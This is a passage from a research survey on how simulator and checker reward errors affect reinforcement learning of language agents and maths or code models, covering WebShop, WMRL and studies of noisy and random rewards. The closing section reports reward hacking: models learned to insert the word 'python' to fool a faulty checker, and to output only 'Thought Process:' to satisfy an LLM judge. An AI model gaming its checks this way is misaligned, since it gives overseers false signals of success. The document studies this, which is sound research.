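Correcting false successes helped most. This agrees with a calculation on the replayed attempts, in which correcting only false successes removed between 72% and 90% of the total error in the advantages. Correcting both kinds of error gave a lower score than correcting false successes alone, and the reason is less clear. Leaving some good attempts underrated could in principle help a policy-gradient learner, but the 5.5-point gap is small enough to be due to chance.

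The baseline of 45.0% also makes the improvement look larger than it may be. In these tests, the simulator predicted each page from the real record of earlier pages instead of from its own predictions. This change alone gave a worse result than ordinary simulator training, which reached 56.5%. When the researchers kept the simulator's usual input and used real rewards in half of the groups, the agent scored higher than with ordinary simulator training at updates 90 and 120 but lower at update 150, with 54.0%. Wrong rewards therefore seem to hurt these agents, but correcting the rewards does not reliably improve the final score.

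### Choosing which groups to check

If researchers can replay only a few groups in the real shop, they could choose the ones with the most likely errors. But suppose the simulator labels all eight attempts successes, and each has only a 1% chance of being a real one. The probability that all eight are false is then about 92%, in which case correcting them changes no advantage. Mao and colleagues instead check the groups where they expect corrections to change the advantages most. For each update:

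1. A simple text classifier estimates each attempt's chance of real success.
2. The method draws 128 possible sets of true labels from these chances and calculates how much each would change the group's advantages.
3. It replays the four groups, out of 16, with the largest average change and replaces their labels. The other groups keep their simulated labels.

The researchers applied this method for 45 updates to the agent that had trained for 75 updates in the simulator. It then completed 61.0% of the 200 test tasks, compared with 53.5% when they checked random groups and 59.5% when they checked the groups with the most likely errors. On another 500 tasks, the figures were 62.0%, 55.0% and 58.2%.

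The gain of 7.5 points over random checks depends partly on how poorly that particular random run did. The researchers also tried checking fewer and more groups:

| Share of groups checked | Random checks | Checks by expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 62.0% | 59.5% |
| 25% | 53.5% | 61.0% |
| 50% | 58.5% | 60.5% |

Random checking did best with the fewest checks, which suggests that results varied widely between training runs. The most reliable comparison used three training runs per method, all starting from the untrained agent. Checking by expected effect scored an average of 2.5 points higher than random checking on the 200 tasks and 3.0 points higher on the 500, and it was ahead in every run. In a comparison planned in advance, which used a different way of processing rewards and 500 fresh tasks, the gain was 2.0 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.30).

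A more accurate classifier did not produce a better agent. Mao and colleagues fitted a simple classifier and a much larger neural network to the same 2,048 labels. The network was right about 91% of the time and the simple classifier about 74%. But the agent trained with checks chosen using the network succeeded on 54.6% of the 500 tasks, compared with 61.4% for the simple classifier. Each result comes from one training run. Across seven classifiers, accuracy also did not predict how much the chosen corrections would change the advantages.

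The researchers trained agents with these checks only in WebShop, mostly with one agent model and one run per setting. For the household tasks of ALFWorld, they only analysed recorded attempts. The method again chose corrections with a larger effect than random ones (an average change in advantage of 0.42 against 0.23). But on these tasks the simulator produced 97 false failures and only 45 false successes, so the importance of false successes in WebShop may not carry over to other environments.

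### Bias and noise in simulated rewards

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) studied agents that compete in machine-learning contests, where measuring the real reward means training a model on real data. They split the simulator's reward for an attempt τ into three parts:

$$\hat r(\tau) = r(\tau) + b(\tau) + \xi(\tau).$$

Here r is the real score, b is the bias that remains after averaging many simulator scores of the same attempt, and ξ is noise that averages to zero.

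Subtracting the group's mean reward removes any bias shared by all attempts in the group, so the advantages stay the same if the simulator scores every attempt 0.2 too high. But if it scores only the attempts with large neural networks 0.2 too high, the agent learns to prefer large networks, and simulating more attempts does not correct this.

Yang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the expected gap between the agent's score after T updates and the best possible score is at most

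$$(\text{a term that shrinks to zero as } T \text{ grows}) + c_1B^2 + c_2\,\eta\left(V + \frac{c_3\sigma^2}{n}\right),$$

where B is the largest bias, σ the largest standard deviation of the noise, n the number of attempts per group and η the size of each update. V is the variance that remains with real rewards, and the c's are constants. Smaller updates or larger groups reduce the effect of noise, but neither reduces the bias term. The formula is an upper limit on the damage, so a large bias does not have to hurt the agent. Its assumptions also rule out mediocre policies on which learning could stall, and neural networks rarely guarantee that.

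Their remedy, WMRL, runs about 10% of the groups for real. It uses the paired scores to learn a correction for the simulator's bias, and gives the real groups more weight to reduce the effect of noise. The table shows the average leaderboard percentile of nine-billion-parameter agents in contests they had not trained on.

| Training | Average percentile | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | – |
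| Real rewards only | 18.8 | 1,174 |
| Simulated rewards only | 16.1 | 330 |
| Mixture without corrections | 16.8 | not given |
| Mixture with noise correction | 18.0 | not given |
| Mixture with bias correction | 19.4 | not given |
| Mixture with both (WMRL) | 21.6 | 349 |

Training on uncorrected simulated rewards produced about 70% of the improvement that real rewards did, with less than a third of the compute. Correcting the bias helped more than correcting the noise, and the same was true for a smaller agent and on a second benchmark. This fits the theory, although the differences are only one or two percentile points.

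The bias correction can change the spacing between scores but never reverses their order. When Mao and colleagues used WMRL in WebShop, the correction moved one attempt's advantage from 0.20 to −1.07 without changing the order of the group. With random checks and training from the start, WMRL reached 61.0% on the 200 tasks, compared with 55.0% for the simulator's uncorrected scores. Rounding the simulator's scores to success or failure worked as well as correcting them, reaching 61.5%.

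### An invented reward that changed the next action

A false reward can also change an agent's behaviour before any training, because a language agent reads its earlier rewards when it chooses its next action. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a text adventure called Detective. The agent was in a closet and tried the command "dance". The simulator returned a message that it could not dance there, but also added ten points to the agent's score. The agent concluded that amusing actions earn points and tried "sing" next.

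The researchers used such episodes as examples from which another copy of the model would learn, so the mistake could have entered its training data. They present the case as an illustration and do not estimate how often it happens. They also tested how much simulation to use when generating examples:

| Simulation in each example | Score on Detective | Average score on five games |
|---|---|---|
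| None, a single decision from a real situation | 82.9 | 49.8 |
| One simulated reply between two decisions | 71.8 | 40.1 |
| Up to 100 decisions in the simulator | 42.7 | not tested |

Less simulation worked better on average, but not in every game. In Acorncourt, the agent scored 53.6 with one simulated reply and 34.9 with none. Every kind of simulation error could affect these scores, including a case where the simulator wrote the agent's next command into its own reply, so the comparison does not isolate the loss caused by invented rewards.

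### Random errors in training on checkable answers

Researchers have studied random reward errors much more closely in language models that answer maths and programming questions. A checking program scores each answer by comparing it with an answer key or running tests on it. There is no simulator, so this training is not model-based. The results are relevant here because most of these models also learn by GRPO or a similar method, but the results do not show how an agent responds to a learned simulator's errors. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of such checkers up to September 2026 and found no training studies of checkers for agents that act over many steps.

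Suppose the checker wrongly accepts a share a of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects a share b of correct ones, at random. A correct answer then earns 1 − b on average and an incorrect one earns a, so the difference is

$$J = 1 - a - b.$$

If the checker gets 40% of all labels wrong, J is 0.2, and correct answers still earn more on average. At 50%, J is zero and the reward contains no information. Above 50%, incorrect answers earn more. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of *Rate or Fate?* (2026), noise that leaves J positive only slows learning, a J of zero leaves the model drifting, and a negative J makes it collapse. In the paper's programming experiments, wrongly accepting answers did more harm than wrongly rejecting them at the same J.

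In some experiments, models tolerated a lot of noise in their rewards. In 2025, Lv and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, while training with correct rewards raised it to 75.9%. But a Llama model collapsed with only 30% of the rewards reversed, even though J was still 0.4.

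Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model to write short programs. With up to 20% noise applied by group, its average score stayed within one percentage point of the noise-free result, and at 30% it stayed within about two points. They warn that larger losses are possible and that these figures do not establish a general limit. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the same study, flipping 10% of individual labels instead of whole groups lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

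How group-relative advantages are calculated may explain part of this difference. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and the checker reverses every label, all advantages remain zero. If it reverses only one, that wrong answer gets an advantage of 2.65. But reversing every label in a group with both right and wrong answers reverses the advantages, so group-level noise can still do harm.

### Learning from random or wrong rewards

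In another 2025 study, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards unrelated to its answers. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Random rewards favour no answer on average, so the improvement must come from something other than information in the reward.

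Several later studies tried to identify the source:

- *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the improvement to test problems that the model had seen before. Gupta and Joshi report that, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could complete 54.6% of them exactly, compared with 3.8% for Llama. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
- *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also links the largest gains to memorised test sets. On a newer set, LiveMathBench, accuracy improved only slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random.
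- Shao and colleagues pointed to clipping, a rule that limits how far each update can move the model, which may strengthen habits the model already has. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this. According to Gupta and Joshi, it finds the effect of clipping too small to explain the gains and reports gains in models outside the Qwen family too.
- *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) argues that some random updates strengthen useful behaviour that the starting model can already produce. Its experiments used an OLMo model, and the result depended on the stage of training from which the model started.

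These explanations can each account for part of the effect. None of them requires random rewards to teach the model anything new about mathematics.

Shao and colleagues had also trained models on answer keys that were supposed to be entirely wrong, and reported gains of up to 24 points. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked those keys and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. On MATH-500, a model trained with those correct answers removed scored 9 points lower than one trained on a correct key. On two other groups of tests, it scored 8.5 to 10 points lower. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. This result undermines the claim that models learn mathematics from wrong answer keys, but it does not explain the gains from random rewards,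 which use no answer key.

The wrong keys in this experiment also differed from random noise because they contained mistakes that the model itself tended to make, so training rewarded it for repeating them. The average drop in score across five benchmarks grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys to 9.8 points with 100%. In a separate test, models trained to write database queries on data with real mistakes by human annotators scored 5 to 12 points lower than models trained on corrected data.

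*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used similar wrong keys, made from the model's most common wrong answers, and found that models tolerated them better. Most models stayed close to the noise-free result when up to 30% of the keys were wrong. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% on maths and science questions, but Llama models got worse at 50%, as did Qwen models on graph problems. Tolerance therefore depends on the model and the subject, yet most of the evidence comes from Qwen models. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used Qwen.

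### Errors that a model learns to trigger

A small error rate can do more damage than a large one if the model can learn to trigger the error. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to include the word, and its real accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct checker. When a similar error occurred only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. In another study, a language model that judged answers often accepted empty phrases that sound like the start of an explanation. After training, 94% of the outputs were just "Thought Process:".

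An optimiser finds such errors for the same reason a planner tends to pick overestimated plans. The number of false successes in WebShop grew as the agent trained, so they may be closer to this kind of error than to random noise. The agent's real success rate continued to rise despite them.

False successes do little harm if training does not make them more common. Gupta and Joshi describe a programming experiment in which the tests accepted some incorrect programs. The faulty tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2 points, and the false successes did not increase over 800 training steps.
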